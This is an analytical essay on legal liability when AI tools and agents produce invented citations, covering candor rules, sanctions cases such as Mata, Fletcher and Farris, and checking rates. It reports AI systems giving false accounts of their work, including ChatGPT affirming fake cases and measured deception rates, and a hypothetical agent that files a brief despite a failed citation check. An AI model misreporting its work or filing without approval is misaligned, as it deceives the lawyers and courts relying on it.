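A *false statement of law* includes a citation to a case that does not exist, because the lawyer is telling the court that another court decided it. An advocate need not give an impartial account of the law or vouch for the evidence, according to a comment to the rule in the version that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes. A separate paragraph of the rule requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority that they know to be directly against them, if the other side has missed it. Because this duty depends on what the lawyer knows, a lawyer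 who relies on an agent that never finds the case has nothing to disclose.

A *tribunal* can be a court, an arbitrator whose decision binds the parties, or an agency that is deciding a dispute.

The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, the page of definitions in the Model Rules, defines *knowingly* as with "actual knowledge of the fact in question", though a disciplinary body may infer that knowledge from circumstances. The rules use "reasonably should know" to cover a lawyer who was merely careless.

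The *duty to correct* lasts until the proceeding ends. Under the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, that happens when an appeal court has affirmed the judgment or the time for review has passed. The duty can continue after the lawyer withdraws from the case. It also overrides confidentiality, as the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2013-02* (2013) explains in connection with false evidence, so a lawyer must correct the record even if that means revealing something her client would rather keep private.

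A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it has usually been incompetent and careless, but she has not lied, because she believed the case was real. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), this changes when she learns that the material is false, or has strong notice that it is, and still presses it on the court. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did this when they vouched for cases that their opponents and the judge had been unable to find. The judge found that they had consciously avoided the truth. He needed a finding of that kind because he had raised sanctions himself. When a judge does that, the lawyer has no 21-day period to withdraw the filing, so the federal appeals court for New York requires bad faith.

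The safe course for a lawyer who finds errors in a filed brief is to act at once. In the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the judges accepted that a lawyer had first learned of the errors in her brief from the court. They wrote that if she had discovered the errors earlier, she should have told the court immediately and asked to file a corrected brief.

### The log that nobody opened

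Suppose a lawyer has until Friday to oppose a motion to dismiss. She tells an agent to research and draft the brief and file it through her court account. The draft cites a case that does not exist. The agent looks up each cited case in a legal database, fails to find that one, and records the failed search in its log, but it leaves the citation in and files the brief. The lawyer never opens the log.

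A lawyer whose AI agent files a brief she has never seen has not made a reasonable inquiry, but she has probably signed the brief. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing made through a person's electronic account, with her name in the signature block, counts as her signature if she authorised it. Judges could disagree about whether a general instruction to an agent counts as authorisation. In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide a related question, whether a company signs a paper when its human agents do. If the lawyer had told the agent to wait for her approval and it filed anyway, she could argue that the brief was unsigned. The court must strike an unsigned brief unless she promptly signs it.

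Whether the lawyer *knew* that the citation was false matters for candor, and in New York's federal courts it would often matter for Rule 11 too. In the ordinary sense of the word, she did not know. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), which Klinedinst's *Hear No Evil, See No Evil* quotes, the Supreme Court held that a person with actual knowledge of something "must in fact be aware of it". A retirement saver had received documents about his plan's investments but did not remember reading them, and the Court ruled that receiving them was not enough to give him actual knowledge. The Court was interpreting a pensions statute, but the lawyer's unread log is a close parallel.

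A disciplinary authority would probably respond that she was wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge only if a person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) applies the doctrine to lawyers whose clients may be using them to commit fraud. If the facts a lawyer already knows make fraud highly probable, a "conscious, deliberate failure to inquire" counts as knowledge. JD Supra reports that Colorado's ethics committee reads "actual knowledge" the same way.

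Opinion 491 expressly does not address litigation. Its reasoning should carry over, because the Model Rules define "knows" once for all the rules, but it would not clearly cover this lawyer. She knows that AI systems sometimes invent cases, which is different from believing that this brief probably contains one. If her agent had filed fifty briefs without an error, her confidence in the next one would be reasonable, even though failing to check it would not be. So the more reliable the agent, the harder it is to show that she was wilfully blind when it made an error. She may also have left the log unopened out of habit rather than deliberately. Under the ABA committee's reading, a failure to act counts only if it was a conscious choice, and it may not meet the *Global-Tech* standard at all.

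Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If the agent had sent her a message headed "1 citation not found" and she had deleted it unread, she would have trouble denying she suspected something. If she had told the agent to stop reporting failed searches because the reports were a nuisance, she would have acted deliberately to avoid learning of them. If the other side had written that it could not find the case and she still had not looked, her position would be close to that of the lawyers in *Mata*.

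A disciplinary authority could also argue from agency law that the lawyer "knew" whatever the AI agent had recorded. Agency law ordinarily attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal if the fact matters to the agent's work, so in a civil case a court might treat a company as knowing what its purchasing manager knew. But a comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of the subject, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Even with a human assistant, attributed knowledge fits poorly with a disciplinary rule that requires actual knowledge. It would also defeat the limits that Rule 5.3 puts on a lawyer's responsibility for an assistant's misconduct.

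The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over contracts that trading programs had made with each other. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer had known. That approach does not work for an agent that chooses its own steps, since its developer knows nothing about the lawyer's brief. American courts do not seem to have decided whether a user counts as knowing what her agent has recorded. My guess is that most would call the lawyer grossly careless and sanction her without finding that she lied.

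A lawyer who opens the log and sees an unresolved citation must correct it, and she can no longer claim that she did not know about it. The automatic notices that Oregon recommends have the same effect. A firm can remove the problem by setting up its system to block the filing of any brief with an unresolved citation.

### Do agents report their own work truthfully?

The lawyer's log was accurate, but agents do not always give accurate accounts of their work. The software that runs an agent can automatically record every search and its result, and this record is fairly dependable if the agent cannot edit it. The model generates the agent's closing summary the same way it generates any other text, so a statement there that every citation was verified may be false. When one of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had provided were real, it answered that they were and that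 legal databases contained them.

OpenAI measured the problem when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, counting a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. On impossible coding tasks, the older model o3 gave deceptive responses 47% of the time and GPT-5 about 17%. When OpenAI removed the images that questions depended on, o3 still answered confidently in 87% of cases and GPT-5 in 9%. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the deception rates were 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5.

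The test with the lost images is the closest to a missing case, since in both the model has to admit that it lacks something it needs. OpenAI designed that test to provoke false answers, so it overstates how often they occur in normal use. These models are also more than a year old, and the steep fall in false answers from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that newer models do better. But even at a rate of 2%, a firm whose agents complete 500 tasks a month would receive about ten false accounts a month.

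A model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence that a citation was checked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the correct answer to test questions. Among cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A lawyer who wants to know whether someone checked a citation should look at the automatic search record or, better, open the case.

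### Three responses from the courts

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the thirteen comments it received called the rule unnecessary. In June 2024 the court decided to rely on existing rules instead and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense" (Paykin, 2026, *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*).

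In *Fletcher* the Fifth Circuit defended that decision. Rule 11 does not govern appeals, but a federal appeals court can discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and has an inherent power to punish abuse of its process. The judges considered these powers well suited to AI cases. General rules have the advantage of needing no definition of AI and no revision when the technology changes.

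The same judges wrote that the problem was getting worse, citing a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that then listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. That number does not show that a certificate would have helped, because lawyers' use of AI was also growing quickly. The better objection to relying on the general rules is that they depend on what a lawyer believed or knew, and a lawyer who has left the checking to an agent may have no belief about a particular citation.

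Part 161 of New York's court rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026, sets a statewide policy that courts should not prohibit AI in preparing papers or require anyone to disclose it (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). It also includes a model rule, which judges may adopt for their own courtrooms, that makes the signature certify a review. The duty to review appears only in this optional rule, although Paykin, a lawyer writing for the state bar association, describes it as statewide. Where judges have not adopted the rule, signers still make the general certification that their papers are not frivolous.

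Where a judge has adopted the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must carefully review it and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done the review and that the paper contains no such material. Unlike Rule 11, the model rule does not limit this certification to the signer's best knowledge and belief, so on its face a lawyer who reviewed a brief diligently but missed one invented quotation has signed a false certificate. The judge "may" impose a sanction but is not required to.

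The certificate helps most when the lawyer has not read the agent's log. She may not know that a citation is false, but she knows whether she reviewed the brief. If she signs the certificate without reviewing it, she has arguably made a knowingly false statement of fact to the court, whatever the agent recorded. That argument is weaker if the agent applied her signature without her involvement, which is another reason not to let the agent file the brief.

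Williams (2026), who works for a New York appellate court, objects in *From Process to Evidence* that the state requires people to understand their tools' limitations without giving them evidence of how often the tools fail, how serious the failures are, and how easily they can be detected. The burden falls hardest on people without lawyers. This objection is strong against the model rule's expectation that users understand AI tools, but weaker against its certificate. Williams himself describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate software support, and people without lawyers can look up most cases for free. The certificate also doesn't cover errors that he thinks no review can find, such as a controlling case that the AI omitted.

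**Requiring disclosure.** In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas issued an early AI order requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had verified its text. Many judges wrote their own orders, and Paykin reports that most have since narrowed or dropped them. Starr's court, by contrast, now requires a first-page disclosure on briefs prepared with generative AI, as Restrepo and colleagues note, although the appeals court above it rejected a special rule for AI.

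With disclosure, the judge and the other side know which citations to check first, which could save time when something goes wrong. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer did not mention AI until the court asked her directly, and the judges spent considerable effort trying to trace the source of her quotations. Having to write the disclosure may also remind a lawyer to check the citations.

The arguments against requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI are mostly practical. A rule has to define AI, and the definition can be too broad. Assembly Bill 8546, before the New York legislature, would require a separate affidavit with any paper drafted with the help of generative AI. Paykin thinks its definition of the term also covers grammar checkers, translation software and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. Canada's Federal Court avoids this problem by requiring a declaration only where AI created content,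 not where it merely suggested changes to human writing. If a court wanted to know which passages came from AI and what the lawyer had asked for, she might also have to reveal part of her strategy or her client's confidences.

Disclosure is also hard to enforce, because a careless lawyer can forget to do it. The New York bill has no penalty for leaving out the affidavit, but a lawyer who knowingly swears a false one risks prosecution for perjury, so a dishonest lawyer would be safer filing none. Once most briefs involve AI, a judge will also learn very little from a notice on the first page. It would be more useful for the lawyer to certify that a named person had opened every case the brief cites, regardless of how she prepared the brief.

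## How courts have punished AI-generated errors

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made invented citations famous, ended in a New York federal court in June 2023. A man was suing an airline over an injury, and the airline had asked the judge to dismiss his claim. His two lawyers researched their reply with ChatGPT because, they said, their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had made. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, his lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

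Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, with each liable for the full amount. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He was punishing both the careless research and the lawyers' decision to keep defending it. Later judges have mostly done the same, so a lawyer's answer when the court first asks about an error often matters as much as the error itself.

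In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), Heather Hersh asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn a sanction against her colleague and their firm. A trial judge had ordered them to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing without a proper investigation. The appeals judges found 16 invented quotations in her brief and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that an earlier court had reversed a sanction it had actually upheld.

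Hersh told the judges that she had relied on public versions of the cases. When they asked which ones, she named several free legal websites and two AI products. The judges read the summaries on those websites and found none of the quotations. Hersh admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, and the judges did not believe she had used it only for that. She had already won the appeal, but they fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

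### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is the reported decision that comes closest to a case about delegating a filing to an AI agent. John Farris pleaded guilty to drug charges, then appealed the trial judge's decision to raise his sentencing range because he played a leading role. The trial court had appointed Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years in practice, to represent him at public expense.

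Howe had a staff member without a law licence upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI product for lawyers, which wrote a first draft. He then edited the draft for six hours in the same file, and he prepared the reply brief the same way. The opinion does not describe CoCounsel's steps, so it is unclear whether the product was acting as an agent in the strict sense. But Howe was in much the same position as a lawyer who receives a finished brief from an agent.

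The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file Farris's lawyer had submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, which were the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two of the court's own earlier decisions. According to the brief, the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when it had actually upheld it. The brief also described *Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he did. Each error made Farris's case look stronger, and lawyers are probably less likely to question errors that favor their side.

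The court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. He admitted everything, and said he was not familiar with CoCounsel and had not used it for an appeal brief before. The judges replied that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong, even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". It did not help Howe that the cases were real, because the court had still received false quotations and misleading arguments.

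The opinion gives lawyers a list of steps that may be relevant when they use AI:

- review and validate what the AI produces;
- consider whether to tell clients about it or obtain their informed consent;
- protect confidential information and privilege;
- adopt firm-wide policies on AI;
- bill honestly for work done with AI;
- keep up with the rules of each jurisdiction.

The judges required only one step on the list, checking the accuracy of every citation. The other steps would not have prevented the problems in Howe's briefs. The list also doesn't cover what an agent may do without asking, because the product in the case drafted text but filed nothing.

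The court's most demanding statement was that Howe fell short because he relied on staff to supervise the AI's work "rather than himself or another attorney". It cited the rule on nonlawyer assistants, which normally lets a lawyer hand work to staff and supervise them. Read literally, the statement means that even a well-trained paralegal cannot be the person who checks an AI-drafted brief. The judges may have meant only that no lawyer had checked this brief. But a firm that plans to have paralegals review its agents' briefs should assume the stricter reading, at least in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers.

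The court did not fine Howe, but it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar and to its own chief judge, who was to consider discipline. It also locked his briefs and ordered a new lawyer to start again, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence. This was a heavy outcome for a lawyer who had answered promptly and honestly. In March the same court had imposed steep sanctions on two other lawyers for fake citations and misrepresentations in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, and the judges in *Farris* noted that they were dealing with the problem again.

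### The powers courts use

American judges have punished these errors with powers that are older than generative AI.

| Power | Court | Conduct it covers | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Federal trial courts | Signing or filing a paper without a reasonable inquiry | Penalise the lawyer and the firm, but only as far as deterrence requires |
| Section 1927 of Title 28 | All federal courts | Unreasonably and vexatiously multiplying the proceedings | Make the lawyer pay the extra costs and fees |
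| Inherent power | All courts | Abuse of the judicial process, ordinarily in bad faith | Anything from a fine to ending the case |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Federal appeals courts | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or breaking a court rule | Discipline the lawyer, including by a fine |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Federal appeals courts | Bringing a frivolous appeal | Award the other side damages and up to double its costs |

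Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals, is a poor fit for many AI cases because an appeal can be sound even if its brief is full of invented quotations. Hersh's appeal succeeded, so it was not frivolous, and the Fifth Circuit relied on Rule 46(c) and its inherent power.

Some trial judges have found a way around the bad-faith requirement, which should limit the use of inherent power against lawyers who were merely careless. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a Louisiana lawyer was suing a small city over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited four cases that did not exist, and the plaintiff's lawyers cited two. All four lawyers learned from the judge that their filings contained fake cases, so neither side seems to have caught the other's. The judge stayed the case and cancelled the trial.

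On each side, one out-of-state lawyer had used AI without checking its output. The judge held that relying on unverified AI output was enough to support a finding of bad faith. One of the two lawyers, Kathleen Wilson, said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, and the judge did not believe her. If other courts adopt this approach, a lawyer could be sanctioned for bad faith without knowing that anything in her brief was false, although a breach of the duty of candor requires that knowledge. The approach is harsh on a lawyer who honestly trusted a new tool, but that excuse has become less convincing each year since *Mata*.

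### What makes the penalty heavier

The number of false citations matters, but it is a poor predictor of the punishment. Hersh had to pay $2,500 for a brief with 21 errors, while Howe lost his client and his fee over three false quotations.

Concealment is a much better guide to the size of the penalty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case, the lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but left the statements of law that had depended on them. The judge called this a coverup. The amounts totalled $110,204, the largest total for an American lawyer in Charlotin's database, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). In Georgia, a lawyer paid $8,000 after first denying using AI and then claiming not to have understood which cases the judge was asking about (Mealey's, *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI*, 2026).

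Two lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case *Lnu v. Blanche* filed a motion to correct their brief without mentioning that AI had caused the errors. In June 2026 the court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised in the motion.

Licensing bodies take the same view. In 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had discovered before a hearing that the AI-generated cases were fake, kept quiet, and then blamed a legal intern.

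In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa recounts a similar lie by a federal prosecutor, who filed invented quotations, probably through carelessness, and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor and referred him for possible discipline.

Courts often do not fine lawyers who admit their errors. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reports that an Oregon firm satisfied the judge by promptly admitting that it had filed two fake citations and taking remedial steps on its own. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves, sitting in Delaware's federal court, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review (Choe-Groves, 2026). She contrasted him with the lawyer in *Mata* who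 knew that a case could not be found and kept silent, but warned that another incident might lead to sanctions.

This leniency is sensible, because a court needs to know quickly which parts of a brief are false. But it means the penalties encourage prompt confession more than checking. A lawyer who never opens a cited case but apologises well the one time somebody notices may do better than a careful lawyer who makes a single mistake and panics. *Farris* is the main exception and may be the better model. The judges gave Howe credit for his honesty but still imposed a real penalty on him for not checking.

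Judges also treat repeated violations as serious. A federal judge in Ohio found two lawyers in contempt, fined them $7,500 and referred them for discipline. He called their conduct the "most egregious, inexplicable, and repeated violations" of Rule 11 he had seen, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

The last factor is harm, which often falls on the client. One New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, which means a party can lose without the court deciding who was right. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, and said the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

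The fine for an AI-generated error can reflect little of the harm it causes. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a California class action in which the plaintiffs' lawyer cited fabricated cases. The judge fined him $250 and found that he could not adequately represent the class, which delayed a settlement for class members who probably didn't know about the brief.

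### The signer, the firm and the vendor

Courts almost always punish the lawyer who signs the filing. Cases are harder when a lawyer signs something a colleague wrote. American courts usually require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, who often signs a brief that is already finished. In *Withers*, both local lawyers admitted that they had not reviewed the filings or known that AI was used. The judge held that they had violated Rule 11 too, though the two lawyers who drafted the briefs bore more responsibility.

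A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026, finding that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief with false AI-generated authorities but imposing $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said the filing had reached him at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing him seems fair, but it weakens the reason for requiring a local signature. If a late draft excuses local counsel, the signature protects the court only when he has enough time to check the filing.

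Under Rule 11, a law firm is normally responsible along with the lawyer who signed the filing. Castel held the firm in *Mata* liable, and in 2025 a Colorado judge imposed a $3,000 sanction on a lawyer and her firm together, as Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025) reports. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes and has a similar rule, has discussed a firm's responsibility most fully.

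In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a partner at the large Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief with invented quotations and citations. Opposing counsel pointed them out five days later. Rollo admitted that he had used generative AI and blamed a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, then complained that opposing counsel should have talked to him before telling the judge. In July the judge replied in *Leiske v. Kidd* (Will, 2026) that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain themselves. The firm had to produce its AI policies, show how it had told the people involved about them, and describe its safeguards against a repeat.

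Since July 2025 the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will accepted these measures as the exceptional circumstances that excuse a firm from joint responsibility. Rollo, who by then had accepted full responsibility, had to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa adds that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had used a tool he was testing, which the firm had not approved for general use. He had given the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not check the authorities himself.

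A good argument for the ruling is that sanctions give a firm no reason to train its lawyers if it pays the same whether or not it trains them. But the firm's safeguards had failed even when used by the person best placed to understand them, and Will's decision spared the firm from paying for that failure. Justice Marshall argued in 1989 that a firm facing sanctions would monitor its lawyers. The Delaware ruling rewards the firm for having written a policy and trained its staff, which is easier than checking whether a partner opened the cases he cited. A court could instead have asked how often the firm audited its briefs, or whether its software could block a filing with an unchecked citation.

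None of these decisions penalised a vendor. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, firms and parties, not to the company that sold the software. The Sixth Circuit named Westlaw's product in *Farris* and warned lawyers about it, but did not ask Thomson Reuters to explain the invented quotations. A client or law firm with a complaint against the vendor would have to bring a separate claim. Rule 11 forbids fining a represented party for its lawyer's bad legal arguments, but it does not protect clients from delay or from losing the case.

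### England

English judges have relied more on the regulators. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a junior barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre instructing the barrister dismissed the problem as minor. A High Court judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

In June 2025 a more senior panel considered whether to go further. It heard the case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The barrister in the first case denied using AI to find her cases, but the judges did not accept her account. They concluded that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to begin them, partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been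 at fault, and proceedings against her alone were a poor way to investigate that. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators.

The panel also warned that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps against the misuse of AI, and that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so. This resembles the order in *Leiske*, but the warning to individual managers is more explicit.

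The barrister Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucinations or fake citations by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's worldwide database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Lawyers account for fewer than half. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, of which 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. The lawyers' share is similar worldwide, at more than 800 out of over 2,000, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), an article for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

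Courts can make people without lawyers pay for AI-generated errors, even though these litigants have no law licence to lose. The Fifth Circuit cites a Mississippi case in which the judge ordered a self-represented litigant to pay the other side's cost of responding to his fabricated citations.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, whether or not the court imposed a sanction. It also includes some in which a court discussed AI use without confirming it. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

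The database also cannot show how many errors nobody noticed. A case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania suggests that judges and opponents miss some. The court found eight places in a motion to dismiss where the cited authorities did not support the argument, came from the wrong jurisdiction, or were misquoted. The judge began to draft an order about them, but first waited to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side did not, but it pointed out only one false quotation. Opponents have a strong reason to look for such errors, so more are likely to go unnoticed when only a busy judge reads the brief.

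The total number of filings that lawyers and others have prepared with AI is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. That rate understates how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because most of the 40 million cases, which include many small debts and evictions, probably never involved a legal brief, and many of the briefs that lawyers did file were written without AI. A useful rate would count only AI-assisted briefs, and no court collects that figure.

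The entries contain little information about the tools involved, because courts often do not find out which were used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the lawyer entries. ChatGPT was the most common, but about 30 to 40 of the entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers. Lawyers who buy a professional product therefore still need to check its output. These counts do not show how the risk of legal products compares with that of ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each.

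### Do sanctions deter?

Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. By that standard, the early numbers are discouraging. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. All but a few of these came after newspapers around the world had covered *Mata*. A statistical analysis on Social Science Space called the 2025 growth an "explosion".

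But in the same years, lawyers' use of AI grew, courts became better at spotting the problem, and Charlotin had more help finding decisions. The rise shows that sanctions did not stop the errors, but not what would have happened without sanctions.

The worldwide quarterly total has since begun to fall. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though that figure will rise as he finds more decisions. Still, cases fell by almost a fifth between the first quarter and the third while AI use was probably still growing, which suggests that something has improved.

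Charlotin attributes the fall in cases mostly to better AI models and tools. He is probably right that they explain most of it, since the fall was quick and newer models invent fewer citations. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could test this. Both groups can use the better models, but only lawyers can lose a licence and regularly hear about sanctions in training. If cases involving lawyers are falling much faster, the threat of sanctions is likely part of the reason. If both groups' cases are falling at the same rate, better software is probably the cause.

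Court warnings have not always prevented further errors either. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, but he trusted that she had learned her lesson and did not fine her. She gave the court a sworn declaration that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candor, and about three months later she filed the *Fletcher* brief. Wilson, the out-of-state lawyer in *Withers* who said that she had not known what a hallucinated case was, attended a hearing about the ones in her filing on January 20, 2026. On March 16 and 18 she submitted documents with nonexistent cases and statutes to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana. Two lawyers do not make a trend, and those who learned from a warning do not appear in the records a second time. But a warning in open court is about as strong a lesson as a lawyer can receive without losing money, and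 it did not stop either of these lawyers from making further errors.

The financial incentive to check citations is also weak. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee values her time at $300 an hour and needs two hours to check every citation in a brief. Checking costs her $600, a fifth of the median penalty of $3,000. If only money mattered, she would save by not checking unless at least one unchecked brief in five led to a penalty. The real risk must be far lower. Lawyers who check do so for other reasons, such as duty to the client, pride in the work and fear of bad publicity. Bad publicity would probably hurt a well-known partner more than any fine, but a lawyer with few clients and too many cases has less to fear from it.

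Larger fines would change that calculation, but most of the lawyers in these cases were not weighing costs and benefits. They believed that the AI was right or that somebody else had checked. A penalty does little to deter someone who sees no risk, and Rollo had taken several courses on AI ethics and led training at his firm. Sanctions are more likely to work on firms, which can adopt a checking procedure once and apply it to every brief. Courts could encourage this by making such a procedure part of the penalty. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the sanctioned firm, so the whole firm, not only the two lawyers, had to change how it worked.

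Sanctions are best suited to fake cases, which anyone can detect by looking them up. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) stresses that AI tools also produce false claims and quotations that are much harder to find. Other errors involve no false statements. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. An opponent who notices a needless concession will accept it and has no reason to report it to the judge.

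## Whether human review catches an agent's mistakes

Bars and courts rely on a person to check an agent's work, but their rules do not say how many mistakes that person must find. The number that get through depends on three things. If an agent produces N items, a share p of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones, then:

errors that survive = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a litigation firm's agents produce 2,000 citations in a year and 1% of them are wrong. If an associate checks every citation and catches 90% of the errors, she finds 18 of the 20 wrong citations, and the other two reach a judge.

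A better agent lowers p, but it also encourages the firm to hand over more work. If the agents made half as many mistakes per brief and the firm used them for three times as many briefs, three bad citations would get through instead of two. Checking can also become harder. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting prompts and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share that pointed to no real case, or to a case with a different name, was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Models released since then probably invent fewer cases, as Charlotin's figures for 2026 suggest, but a reviewer with the same hours still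 has more to read.

### Testing an agent on a sample of its work

ABA Formal Opinion 512 lets a lawyer rely on a tool's summaries of contracts she has not read if she has already tested it on a smaller set. Suppose she has 4,000 supply contracts. She picks 60 at random, compares each summary with the contract, and finds no errors. An agent that gets 5% of contracts wrong would still produce an error-free random sample of 60 nearly 5% of the time, because 0.95^60 is about 0.046. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out only error rates above about 5%, so as many as 195 of the 4,000 summaries could be wrong.

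That figure is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. Whether it is low enough depends on what the summaries are for. A client who wants a rough picture of its renewal dates can probably accept it. A buyer about to acquire the company that holds the contracts may not, because missing one clause that lets the company's biggest customer leave could matter more than all the other summaries.

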